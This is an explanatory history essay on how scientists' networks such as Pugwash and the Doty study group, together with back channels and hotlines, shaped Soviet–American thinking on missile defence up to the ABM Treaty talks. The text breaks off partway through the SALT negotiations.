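# Expert networks, back channels and hotlines in crises and sudden negotiations

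## What expert networks, back channels and hotlines are

A standing expert network is a group of specialists from rival states who meet repeatedly and keep in touch whether or not their governments are negotiating. The best known is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which has brought Soviet (later Russian) and Western scientists together since 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. Governments also communicate privately through back channels, which bypass the normal diplomatic route, and hotlines, which connect leaders directly. American and Chinese AI scientists now hold similar meetings, and in September 2026 their governments agreed to set up a line for warnings about serious AI incidents.

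Contacts between experts take years to build and produce no visible results for most of that time. Much of the case for maintaining them therefore rests on their usefulness in the few days or months when a crisis breaks out or an unplanned negotiation opens.

### Kinds of contact

Political scientists often use the term *epistemic community* for experts who influence policy. *Introduction* (Haas 1992), which opened a journal issue on the subject, gives the standard definition. An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised competence in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share values, beliefs about what causes the problem they work on, standards for judging whether a claim is sound, and a practical project they want carried out. Haas traces their influence to uncertainty.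 Leaders who do not understand a technical problem may not even know where their own interests lie, so they ask specialists, some of whom end up with posts in government.

A common example is the group of Americans who worked out the theory of nuclear arms control in the 1950s and 1960s. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traced how the group developed its ideas at home, how the United States government took them into negotiations, and how they spread to the Soviet Union. The group was made up of several factions that had rivals in common.

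A standing network need not be an epistemic community, because its members can disagree about causes and remedies for decades and still call each other. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, think Pugwash was closer to an international non-governmental organisation than to an epistemic community in Haas's sense.

*Track two dialogue* means unofficial policy talks between people who do not represent their governments. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term in 1981, though the practice is older. In *track 1.5* dialogue, some officials also take part. Track one is ordinary diplomacy. *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, an overview from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that runs unofficial dialogues, gives an example of each unofficial kind. The China–US Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue, which ran from 2004 to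 2019, was track 1.5, with think-tank experts and retired officials meeting serving officials and officers. The Oslo Accords of 1993 between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization grew out of track two talks that later became official. A contributor to Canadian Government Executive objects to calling any of this "diplomacy", arguing that only people who represent a state can conduct diplomacy. Participants usually hope to influence thinking at home. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), the talks can also keep communication open when officials have stopped speaking.

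A *back channel*, by contrast, is used by governments. Leaders, or people they trust, exchange messages privately without involving the foreign ministries or the negotiating teams. During the strategic arms talks of 1969 to 1972, President Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, used one with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, while the official delegations met elsewhere. The messenger can be an ambassador, a journalist or a physicist, as long as the leadership behind the messenger has actually approved the message, which makes it an *authorised message*. Without that approval, the message is only one person's opinion, and the listener may be unable to tell the difference.

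The *hotline*, officially the Direct Communications Link, is the link between Washington and Moscow that the two governments agreed on in June 1963. It carried written text rather than voice. A writer in the Pugwash Newsletter (1964) gave much of the credit for it to the official disarmament conference in Geneva. Leaders on both sides used the hotline during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967.

A *confidence-building measure* is a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons or technology. Advance notice is the typical example. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to announce their large military manoeuvres beforehand. They did not have to give up any weapons, only to give notice so that their neighbours could know the troop movements were an exercise.

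### Deterrence and the second strike

Most of what the nuclear scientists discussed assumes some knowledge of deterrence. A state deters a nuclear attack by making sure it could retaliate. A *first strike* is an attack made before the other side has fired, typically against its missiles, bombers and submarines so that it cannot use them. A *second strike* is retaliation with whatever survives. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack destroys 900. The remaining 100 could still ruin 100 cities, and an enemy who knows this has little reason to attack. If the attack would destroy all 1,000, the situation is far more dangerous, because the owner has a reason to fire early in a crisis and the enemy has a reason to fire even earlier. *Strategic stability* means that neither side gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons.

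Deterrence reverses some old military common sense. The American strategist Bernard Brodie, whom Adler quotes, wrote in 1946 that the main job of the armed forces had until then been to win wars, but would now have to be to prevent them. Deterrence also means that each side is safer when the other is confident that it can retaliate, which is why some scientists came to see missile defences as dangerous.

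### Pugwash

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was much larger than its designers expected. Fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the exclusion zone, and one man died. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* begins its account with "Man's Peril", a BBC broadcast on the danger of nuclear war that the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave that December. Russell then wrote a manifesto in close cooperation with the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie. Eleven people signed it, including Albert Einstein, and ten of them had won or would later win a Nobel prize. Only one signatory, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, lived in the Soviet bloc. The Russell–Einstein manifesto, published in July 1955, called for scientists to meet and discuss the bomb.

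The organisers first planned to meet in India, but the Suez crisis of 1956 prevented this. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American steel magnate, had offered to pay for a meeting at his estate in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and 22 scientists from ten countries met there in July 1957. The lists collected with *Participants in Third Pugwash Conference of Nuclear Scientists* (1958) include fourteen physicists, a few chemists and biologists, two medical men and one lawyer. Seven participants came from the United States and three from the Soviet Union. The count of 22 leaves out the Australian physicist Eric Burhop, who attended, because the organisers worried about how his left-wing views would look. Scientific Russia, a Russian science news site, also counts among the Soviet participants Vladimir Pavlichenko, an official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences who is not on the list.

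Participants in the Pugwash meeting were personally invited as individuals, but their independence from their governments was open to question. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had worked on the American bomb, arrived afraid that the Russians would recite their government's public position and force the Americans to recite theirs. In an account he drafted a few weeks after the meeting (*Leo Szilard*, Szilard 1987), he found the informal conversations more revealing than the sessions, because a man could listen and "respond with a frown or a smile" without having to say anything. But the communist countries sent official delegations, and Kraft and colleagues cite a political scientist who doubted in 1971 that Pugwash always qualified as non-governmental. They raise a similar question about Western participants because of their links to government agencies, including intelligence.

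Funding raised the same kind of suspicion. Eaton paid for the first, second and fifth conferences, but he also praised the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and attacked American foreign policy, and newspapers treated the conferences as his. Sachse, in *Patronage Impossible*, identifies the final provocation as a September 1960 wire report in which Eaton spoke of "his" Pugwash scientists. The organisers, who had already begun to look for other money, publicly distanced themselves from him. An Austrian foundation largely paid for the third and fourth conferences, private donors gave anonymously, and during the 1960s the science academy of each host country generally covered the costs. Academy funding was steadier, but it gave institutions close to the host government a role in the arrangements.

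Pugwash's small Continuing Committee chose the participants and topics. Discussions were private, but a statement of findings went out afterwards to politicians and the public. By 1962 the annual conference had grown to 175 people, and national groups and smaller study groups did much of the work between meetings. Official suspicion faded slowly over the 1960s and 1970s. Pugwash and its long-serving secretary general, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The organisation still works on nuclear dangers and the responsibilities of scientists, according to Rethinking Security (2025).

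### What a network might supply when time is short

A government in a sudden crisis has little time to prepare. Years of earlier meetings might help it by supplying proposals already worked out, concepts that both sides understand, people who know and trust one another, or a working route to decision-makers. It is useful to distinguish these because a network can have one of them and lack the rest.

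Negotiators who suddenly need a draft limit, or a way to check that the other side is keeping to it, can use a proposal that specialists from both countries have already debated. Rotblat described Pugwash in 1967 as a channel where "ideas could be ventilated before they were taken up officially". Research on other kinds of conflict offers some support for this. Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar (2023), in *Track 2 Dialogues*, reviewed studies of unofficial talks between hostile groups and found that workshops had supplied later negotiations with new ideas, maps and lists of suitable experts. One of the studies they cite concludes that ideas pass to governments most readily in times of change, when leaders are looking for new ones. A proposal can go unused for years before that happens.

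Shared concepts are less tangible. If both delegations already know what a second strike is and why a vulnerable missile force is dangerous, they can begin with numbers and sites instead of spending months defining terms. But people can also learn these concepts without meeting. A Soviet official could reach the same understanding by reading American journals or listening to American officials explain their worries.

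Personal trust matters most when a claim can't be checked in the time available. "This is an accident, not an attack" is more believable from someone who has told the truth for twenty years, even when it was awkward. Fisher and colleagues report that empathy and trust usually rise among people in these dialogues, although some studies found that the gains disappeared after participants went home, especially where the conflict continued. Their evidence comes largely from conflicts between ethnic or religious groups, so it applies only loosely to physicists who met year after year.

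None of this is much use unless somebody in power will listen. The addresses filed with Szilard's *Memorandum based on a meeting held on the initiative of Bertrand Russell* (1957) include those of Senator Hubert Humphrey and of Dean Rusk, then head of the Rockefeller Foundation and four years later secretary of state. The American participants in the Moscow conference of late 1960 included Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow, who both had jobs in the Kennedy White House within two months. The Soviet participants' connections were harder to judge. Rostow said after the conference that none of the Americans could tell how much weight "the strand we were privileged to examine" carried in Soviet policy.

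Fisher and colleagues also describe an "autonomy dilemma" in which participants who are close to officials have better information and more influence but become less willing to think critically. A network of insiders may therefore repeat the official positions that Szilard was afraid of hearing, but complete outsiders may have excellent ideas and nobody to give them to.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

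Researchers have mostly had to work from single cases, because few dialogues between nuclear rivals have lasted long and nobody can observe how the Cold War would have gone without Pugwash. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) criticizes this reliance on single cases in research on epistemic communities, which has also concentrated on scientists. Fisher and colleagues found a similar reliance in research on whether the results of unofficial dialogues reach negotiations.

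People tend to pick famous successes as their cases, and a dialogue that met for fifteen years and changed nothing is unlikely to get a book. The record is therefore a poor guide to what a typical dialogue achieves, but the successes can still be useful. If most of the value comes from a few large wins, it helps to know how large a win can be, and a well-documented case can show step by step how an idea got from a conference to a minister.

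Good documentation tends to be missing, however, because many of the government papers are still classified and private conversations leave few traces. Kraft and colleagues note that participants or people close to them wrote several of the histories of Pugwash, and that only one in-depth study, Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, places the Soviet group in its international political context. That leaves us heavily reliant on one book. Kissinger and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev both praised Pugwash, but the praise may have been only polite, and it does not establish that Pugwash changed any of their decisions. Kraft and colleagues think Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and "may" have influenced policy directly.

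The hardest problem in judging whether contacts work is that they flourish when relations are already improving. Soviet scientists could go to Nova Scotia in 1957 partly because Khrushchev had relaxed controls after Stalin's death. In 1955 the same thaw had produced the Geneva summit and a large official conference on peaceful nuclear energy, where Eastern and Western scientists met. When scientists talk and governments later sign a treaty, the talks may have helped, or both may have followed from a decision in Moscow that had nothing to do with scientists. When relations are bad, contacts can get too little credit, because a dialogue that only stops things from getting worse will look like a failure.

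### Questions to put to each case

These difficulties rule out a precise estimate of what such contacts are worth, but they leave room for judgement about particular episodes. Five questions do most of the work:

- Who were the contacts, and how did they know one another?
- Whom could they reach on each side?
- Had the leadership approved the message?
- Did it arrive in time to affect the decision?
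- Would the outcome have come anyway?

A story about a heroic messenger can fail on any of these questions. The messenger may have reached only an intelligence officer, delivered a generous offer that no leader had made, or brought a genuine offer after the leaders had settled the matter by another route. The last question is about the *counterfactual effect*, the difference the contact made compared with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe this directly, but a historian can look for substitutes: another channel that carried the same message, an official who already held the same view, or a military or economic reason sufficient by itself. The more substitutes there were, the less credit the contact deserves.

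## How scientists in both countries came to oppose missile defence, 1957 to 1967

During the late 1950s and early 1960s, a group of American scientists came to think that interceptors designed to shoot down nuclear missiles would make nuclear war more likely, even though they seem unthreatening because they harm nobody who does not attack. From 1964 the scientists put their case to Soviet colleagues, at Pugwash conferences and in smaller private meetings, and within a few years some of the most senior Soviet scientists agreed with them.

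### The argument against missile defence

The argument concerns both crises and arms races, and a small example with hypothetical numbers illustrates both.

Suppose two rivals each have 200 warheads, and whichever strikes first can destroy 150 of the other's before they leave the ground. Without defences, the victim can still fire back 50, which is enough to deter the attack. Then each side builds 100 interceptors to protect its cities, and each interceptor stops one warhead. The attacker's interceptors can now stop all 50 of the victim's surviving warheads. If the victim had instead fired first, with all 200 warheads, 100 would have landed.

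| Warheads that land when a country fires | Rival has no interceptors | Rival has 100 interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| its intact force of 200 | 200 | 100 |
| the 50 left after a first strike | 50 | 0 |

A leader who waits in a crisis may therefore lose any ability to retaliate, while one who fires first may suffer no retaliation. Two leaders who do not want a war could still start one if each suspects the other has reasoned the same way.

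The arms race comes from trying to escape this position. To land 50 warheads after an attack, a country facing 100 interceptors needs 150 of its warheads to survive. If a first strike always destroys three-quarters of the force, it must own 600 warheads, instead of the 200 it would need if there were no interceptors. The rival sees an arsenal three times the size, cannot be sure what it is for, and orders more interceptors and warheads of its own.

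Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, explained this reasoning to Soviet scientists in Moscow in December 1967. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' minutes, *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, record him saying that each side must judge the other's actions conservatively, often overreacts, and ends up with more powerful weapons and less security. Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer at MIT, compared the process to a ratchet, which moves forward but not back. He gave the example of missiles with several warheads, which American engineers were developing mainly to get through Soviet defences. Because such a missile could also do more damage than one with a single warhead, the Soviets might take it for part of a first-strike force.

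The conclusion depends on what the interceptors protect. If they stood around missile silos instead of cities, they would help a force survive a first strike and make retaliation more certain. The conclusion also depends on the size of the arsenals. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's former science adviser, told the Moscow meeting that defences would be extremely unsettling if the two countries cut their forces to one or two hundred rockets each, roughly the level in the example. He thought defences might be a good thing if both countries abolished their missiles, since the defences could probably stop the few that a cheat had built in secret.

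Real interceptors were much worse than the ones in the example. The Soviet Union had begun to build a system around Moscow by the start of 1964. In May 1966 Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff told Walt Rostow, by then national security adviser, that a "very small number of missiles" with chaff and decoys could probably overwhelm it. It later emerged that the system could handle only six or seven incoming missiles. The US Strategic Air Command still planned heavy nuclear strikes on the sites, according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017). Planners who would rather overestimate a defence can respond heavily even to a weak one, although Keeny expected only a small effect on American war plans as a whole.

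The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, objects that opponents of US weapons programmes have told this action–reaction story since the early 1960s, and that it goes largely unchallenged because few people know how the two sides behaved. The objection has some merit. The Soviet stockpile kept growing quickly after the 1972 treaty limited defences, so fear of American interceptors cannot explain most of the build-up. But the argument about crises would hold even if each country had built its weapons for entirely domestic reasons.

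### An American idea

In *The emergence of cooperation*, Emanuel Adler traces this way of thinking from American experts to the US government, and only then to the Soviet Union and the 1972 treaty. He treats the process as a kind of evolution, in which the ideas that politicians select survive and spread. He describes Pugwash as a "switchboard" through which people made and kept connections. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, like the image because it allows for a broker as well as a channel.

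The origins of American opposition are easy to document. At the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force, the mathematician Albert Wohlstetter studied whether American bombers and missiles would survive a surprise attack, and his influence made vulnerability a near-obsession there. The economist Thomas Schelling set out a theory of arms control in a 1961 book edited by the strategist Donald Brennan. Wiesner directed the staff of the Gaither Committee, a 1957 government panel, before he first worked on disarmament as a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee. The panel's findings convinced him that "it was not really feasible to protect the American people" in a global nuclear war.

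These people did not object to defence on principle. At least twenty physicists from MIT had worked on an earlier study of air defence, which concluded that the United States could protect itself against Soviet bombers and should start promptly. They were also insiders. Wiesner and the physicists Hans Bethe and Isidor Rabi were among the advisory committee's first members, and Doty served on it later. Rabi and Doty also went to Pugwash.

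The Soviet government's adoption of the idea is harder to date. On 16 January 1964 William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had lunch with Ambassador Dobrynin and suggested that both countries could give up building major missile defences, which he thought would cost at least $15–20 billion. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2021) quotes Dobrynin's memoir on the conversation. American scientists raised the same subject at Pugwash that month, but Moscow could have heard of the idea from Foster instead.

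Foster's government had not made up its mind, however. In 1967 the United States decided to deploy a thin missile defence. Ruina told the Soviet scientists that it was meant mainly to counter a small Chinese attack, but that Soviet policy had a lot to do with the decision, because American opponents found it hard to argue for holding back while the Soviet Union might go ahead. The American scientists therefore had a practical reason to try to persuade their Soviet colleagues, since they were unlikely to win the argument in Washington while Moscow went on building. Adler's sequence is right about where the idea started, but the scientists took it abroad while they were still arguing for it at home.

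Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, gives more credit to the international contacts. He concludes that Pugwash and the smaller group around Doty did much to win the Soviet Union over to an approach to arms control that had been "quite alien" to it, and that the Americans radically changed its leadership's position on missile defence. He also doubts that the debate was ever purely technical, because the scientists who used figures and calculations were also arguing about how they wanted to live with the other side.

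### The meetings of 1964

The Pugwash conference of January 1964 took place in Udaipur, India. *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989) summarises conversations that year in which the Americans argued that missile defences would not work against a determined adversary and that deploying them would set off a race between offence and defence. They proposed a treaty to limit such defences. Even an ineffective defence can set off a race, because a government cannot test its missiles against the other side's real defences and so buys extra warheads to be safe. The defender ends up with more weapons pointed at it and no real protection.

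Mikhail Millionshchikov, a mechanical engineer and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences who headed the Soviet delegation, was deeply sceptical in January. Most of the Soviet participants knew little of the strategic writing behind the American case. Their country's military still planned to strike first if it believed an American attack was coming, so its officers were unlikely to see the harm in a weapon that rewards striking first. The Soviet government also had a rival proposal, general and complete disarmament, under which each side would keep a small "umbrella" of missiles until the end of the process.

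Later in 1964 Millionshchikov was more sympathetic. Two American scientists who met him before and after the change attributed it to informal meetings in between, according to Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*. The main one that year was a private session in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June, whose programme included anti-missile systems.

This is good evidence for a subject like this one, but it consists of two people's impressions of a third. Both were Americans, who had an interest in believing that their arguments had worked, and accounts of Millionshchikov's views vary. Rather than changing his mind, he may have become more polite, or Moscow may have given him more freedom to speak. His later conduct is consistent with a real change of mind. In December 1967 he proposed that the two groups discuss ways of reducing missile defences "and keeping them thin", and von Hippel names him and the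 physicist Lev Artsimovich, head of the Soviet fusion programme, as the two who helped persuade their government. If Millionshchikov, who led the delegation, changed his mind, other members probably did too, but few of them left any record of what they thought.

Persuasion went both ways. At the 1967 meeting the historian Vladimir Khvostov said he was pleased to hear the Americans discuss offensive and defensive weapons together, which was very different from what he had heard at Udaipur. He added that Soviet proposals had always covered both. Wiesner replied that in 1964 the Americans had only been starting to assess the effects of missile defence, and agreed that the two had to go together. But Doty called the Soviet proposals of 1964 too vague, and irrelevant by 1968. Still, Wiesner's remark makes it unlikely that the Americans arrived in India with a finished doctrine and simply passed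 it on to the Soviets.

Soviet scientists might have reached the same view without meeting any Americans. Evangelista found some who did, including people who never went to Pugwash, by thinking about the problem themselves and reading American arguments. Even Nikolai Talensky, the Soviet general who attended Pugwash most regularly, knew the American theory that mobile missiles are safer from attack, although he could not read English. Either he had read the literature in translation or colleagues had told him about it.

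Conversation still seems to have done more than reading would have. American journals discussed missile defence in terms of American interests, and a Soviet reader could easily take an argument for limiting it as an attempt to keep the Soviet Union undefended. A colleague at a meeting could explain why a limit was in the Soviet interest, answer the objection, and try again six months later if the first attempt failed. Evangelista also thinks that the Soviets who came to oppose missile defence on their own were unusually independent. Without the meetings, opposition would probably have spread more slowly and to fewer of the scientists Soviet leaders trusted.

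### The Doty group

Much of this talking happened outside the main conferences. The idea of a small Soviet–American study group first came up at the Moscow Pugwash conference of 1960. The original plan was for a full-time body of scholars, and in November 1961 the Soviets said they were committed to it. The Americans took longer to find people. Five members of each side's committee discussed the plan for part of an evening at a conference in Cambridge, England, in August 1962. Doty and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, were among the Americans. The leader of the Soviet group, Alexander Topchiev, told them the talks would be important "both for you and for us". He died of a heart attack that December.

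The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *RG XXI-B*, a guide to the group's papers, describes how the group was organised. Its official name was the Committee on International Studies of Arms Control, but members usually called it the Soviet-American Disarmament Study. Richard Leghorn chaired the American side in 1961 and Brennan in 1962. Doty was chair in 1963, when the Ford Foundation provided money, and stayed until the project ended in 1975. Millionshchikov secured the Soviet Academy's cooperation.

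The two sides settled for occasional meetings with a great deal of preparation instead of a permanent staff. Doty went to Moscow in June 1963 with Marshall Shulman, a specialist on the Soviet Union. Before the first session, the Americans drafted papers, assigned topics to speakers and prepared information sheets in Russian. The session ran off the record from 7 to 20 June 1964 and covered missile defence, international tension and the spread of nuclear weapons. Some of the Soviets then went on to New York. Afterwards, Doty and Millionshchikov kept in touch by cable.

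Pugwash held its sessions in private too, but by 1962 the annual conferences had become too large for detailed discussion, and many participants were new to the subject. It was easier to talk over lunch or on a long car journey than in the formal sessions, where colleagues and officials were listening.

Brennan (1963), in *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs*, gives an unusually close view of such conversations. At a lunch in Cambridge in 1962, Talensky mentioned a friend who commanded a division and might use his nuclear weapons without permission if the enemy were about to destroy the division. Brennan asked what would happen if each weapon had a combination lock and only a higher headquarters knew the number. Talensky replied that the division would surely have some clever fellow who could get round it. Vasily Emelyanov, who had recently run the Soviet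 atomic energy agency, said it would still be possible to start a war. The physicist Igor Tamm responded with something like a call for complete disarmament.

Then Brennan drew the arrangement for Artsimovich, who looked at it for a few seconds and said that the distant headquarters might be the White House or the Kremlin, and that it would become a very attractive target. Brennan had never before met a Russian who dealt with such a problem purely on its merits. They then discussed reserve headquarters and the chance that a lock might fail when the weapon was needed. Afterwards Artsimovich put the sketch in his pocket, as Talensky had done with his.

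Nobody knows whether the sketches had any effect in Moscow. Brennan's only evidence is his own judgement that Artsimovich would carry the idea home. The episode does show why repeated private talks mattered, since a single formal session would have produced little beyond the stock answers. Brennan had to try four people to find one who would engage. He also failed to get another scheme across to Artsimovich during a sightseeing trip, and succeeded only when they talked again at the London conference a few days later.

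The bilateral meetings did not continue smoothly. The American committee prepared for a second session in Moscow in the spring of 1965, but by 1966 it had decided to leave talks with the Soviets mainly to Pugwash, which Soviet scientists could now attend more easily. Visits and cables continued, but when the group met again in Moscow on 28–30 December 1967, Doty regretted that there had been little close contact for three years and worried that the two sides had come to see the strategic situation differently. The Vietnam War was another obstacle. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa called it a great gulf between the two sides, and Millionshchikov said that all the Soviet participants felt the same.

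The preparation for that meeting was as careful as before. Three weeks ahead, a colleague carried a letter from Doty (1967) to Millionshchikov in Moscow, along with an article and a list of questions. Someone wrote American participants' initials beside the topics on a copy of the agenda. The Soviets answered with a shorter list. The participants spent the first day on the strategic balance, and Millionshchikov wanted everyone to have time to think before returning to it on the third.

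### How closely the Soviet state watched

In the early years the Soviet government hoped to use the Pugwash conferences to promote its foreign policy. It controlled who could travel and kept the delegation under surveillance. Fabian Lüscher, a historian of the early Soviet group, describes its members' position as a balancing act. They could lose their places if they openly contradicted their government, but the Westerners would stop taking them seriously if they only repeated its positions. Control had loosened by 1964, but officials still followed the discussions. Evangelista notes that one regular Soviet attendee was a KGB agent who could have reported directly to the top leadership.

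The restrictions also affected a planned joint arms control journal. Topchiev and Talensky sat on its editorial board and wanted it to succeed, but in 1962 they had to tell the other members that no Russian edition could be distributed freely in the Soviet Union. They offered to contribute papers and hand out some copies of the English edition under supervision. The Western editors gave up the plan for the time being. Brennan guessed that Soviet officials had seen the danger of printing articles they could not veto on sensitive subjects.

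At the Moscow meeting of December 1967, several men sat silently at the back. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* identifies most of them. They included the first deputy defence minister, a General Staff officer responsible for arms control, a deputy chairman of the commission that ran the defence industry, and a Foreign Ministry staff member. Stepan Korneev of the Academy of Sciences was a KGB colonel and had been an observer at Cambridge in 1962. The American minutes list one of the speakers, Alexander Shchukin, as an academician from an institute in Leningrad, but he was also a lieutenant general and deputy chief of the defence-industry commission.

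Critics can fairly ask what anyone could learn from people in this position, and much in Brennan's notes supports their doubt. Topchiev blamed Western imperialism for his country's troubles in a London speech, and Brennan suspected that Talensky made at least one remark about Soviet missiles so that it would be reported in Washington. Kraft and colleagues mention a harsher charge, that Western scientists who campaigned for arms control unknowingly served Soviet foreign policy.

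That charge fits missile defence poorly, because the Americans made the proposal and the Soviet delegation at first disliked it. The claim that the Soviets could only recite official positions is also exaggerated. Artsimovich told the 1962 conference that scientists were not qualified to repeat the discussions of diplomats, and Brennan did not think he meant only the Westerners. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist supported limits on missile defence while a military man in the same delegation openly opposed them, and their disagreement attracted the attention of political leaders.

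The American participants had ties to their own government too. They met in Washington five days before the first session of 1964, and in 1967 Kissinger was a White House consultant. Doty told the Soviets that the group's views on the strategic balance were close to the administration's and that it had good contacts there. He also promised to say whether he was giving his own opinion, the administration's or the general public's. The Soviet participants could not safely have made the same distinctions aloud, so it was hard for the Americans to know whom they had convinced.

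But someone who cannot speak freely can still take an argument home, and the supervision helped with this by putting people with real authority in the room. An independent Soviet physicist might have been franker, but he could have done less with what he heard. At the 1967 meeting, Shchukin asked whether American multiple warheads were a response to missile defence. George Rathjens, a defence analyst, told him that they were, and added that the Americans were perhaps overreacting.

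The scientists' agreement still had limits. Shortly before official arms talks opened in 1969, Time's *Arms Control* reported that Rathjens and the chemist George Kistiakowsky expected serious trouble, because American and Soviet military doctrine differed over the basic distinction between offensive and defensive forces. However, Georgy Arbatov, who had sat across the table from Rathjens in Moscow, thought the strategic gap between the two countries had largely closed.

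## From the scientists' talks to the ABM Treaty, 1967 to 1972

In the summer of 1967, the leading Soviet scientists in Pugwash were more open to limits on missile defence than their government. When President Johnson pressed the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to accept such limits that June, Kosygin refused. Less than five years later, the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each country only two small defensive sites. Supporters of unofficial dialogue often cite the treaty as their best example, so it matters how much of the change in the Soviet position the scientists caused.

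### Glassboro and the Moscow meeting

Johnson and Kosygin met at Glassboro, New Jersey, on 23 and 25 June 1967. Johnson wanted a date for talks on missile defence, which Kosygin had agreed to in principle three months earlier. Over lunch on the first day, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained why missile defences would make both countries less safe. In a photo caption, the National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused".

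Benjamin Read, a senior State Department official, later summarised the exchanges in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*. Kosygin said that offensive weapons were a much bigger cause of tension than missile defences, and that he would agree with McNamara only if the two countries considered both together. McNamara replied that he was proposing this. Kosygin was also shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones, and thought this was a commercial way to look at the problem. The price difference was central to the American case, because an attacker who can add missiles for less than the cost of stopping them can always get through. But to Kosygin, whose country had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War, it sounded like an argument for leaving cities undefended to save money.

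On the second day, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kosygin still thought the American proposals covered only defences, and Johnson again told him they did not. Kosygin offered to return with a delegation of experts if Johnson really wanted to discuss disarmament, but he saw little chance of progress while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled. He never really engaged with the argument that defences encourage a first strike. He rejected a limit on defences alone, as Soviet scientists had in 1964.

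Opinion in Moscow was less settled than Kosygin's answers suggested. The Soviet delegation had split openly over missile defence at that year's Pugwash conference, and in the autumn someone senior allowed the private meetings with Paul Doty's group to resume. Doty wrote to McNamara on 2 October that the head of the Soviet group, Mikhail Millionshchikov, might have clearance from the top (National Security Archive, 1967). Doty had heard that Kosygin himself had approved the plan, and that private technical talks could start before the American election of November 1968, though official talks probably could not. If this was right, Kosygin was willing to let scientists discuss missile defence in December, even though he had refused to discuss it in June.

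The American government also took an interest. An intelligence report, the National Security Archive's *Soviets Invite US Scientists to Arms Control Meeting* (1967), passed on news of the invitation. On 5 December the American scientists met officials from the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The National Security Archive's *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967) show that almost everyone in the group thought the most useful result would be getting the Soviets into official talks.

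At the Moscow meeting, according to the minutes of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Millionshchikov recalled that the Soviet side had not even thought Jack Ruina's 1964 proposal to ban missile defences worth analysing. The destruction of the war was still so vivid that the proposal was something "we could not put to our own public". He was now very interested, because the Americans were willing to limit offensive weapons as well, but he was not ready to take the idea to his government. He said that if he recommended it to a Soviet leader, the leader would examine him like a student, and he did not yet have the answers.

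Others were harder to persuade. Anatoly Blagonravov, an aerospace engineer, accepted that defences might lead the other side to build more missiles, but thought both countries would keep improving their missiles whatever happened to defences. Alexander Shchukin, the general from the defence-industry commission, argued at length that it was perfectly moral to improve defences at any level of armament. He also said a defence thin enough to leave the balance unchanged would be a "cobweb" that stopped nothing.

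The two groups left with a list of eleven questions. They included whether the countries could agree on limits for missile defence, whether to treat the defence of cities separately from the defence of missile sites, and how far limits could go without inspectors. The 1972 treaty settled all three. It allowed each country one site to defend a city and one to defend missiles, and each country checked on the other with its own satellites and radars. Doty had also suggested equal numbers of interceptors, which the treaty also required. But any competent negotiators would have faced the same questions, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that the scientists' list had an effect.

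### The strategic arms talks

The governments announced in July 1968 that they would hold talks, after consultations that Nazarkin traces back to 1964. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August made it politically impossible for Johnson to begin them. President Nixon then spent most of 1969 reviewing American policy. By that spring Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, was telling an American diplomat that Moscow had become suspicious because of the delay and American claims that the Soviet Union was building a first-strike force. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969.

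Shchukin, now a member of the Soviet delegation, and Henry Kissinger, now Nixon's national security adviser, had both taken part in the Moscow talks of December 1967. Neither was an obvious convert, since Shchukin had argued for missile defence and Kissinger had spoken mainly about Vietnam. But both had already heard the other side's experts discuss the problem in detail, as few officials in either government had.

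*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) describes a dispute within the American government over missile defence. In March 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, proposed a system called Safeguard, with twelve sites across the United States. He and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a much better defence than anything the Soviets could build. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought that missile defences were dangerous and wanted to ban them. The agency's director, Gerard Smith, led the American delegation at SALT.

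The argument changed in August 1969, when the Senate split 50–50 on money for the first phase of Safeguard and the vice-president had to break the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for twelve sites any time soon, so they joined the other faction in supporting a strict limit, though for the opposite reason. They wanted to hold the Soviet Union to the same low number that Congress would allow at home.

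| | American proposal on sites | Soviet response |
|---|---|---|
| April 1970 | one or two for each country | accepted low limits in principle |
| 1971 | four American, one Soviet | insisted on equal numbers |
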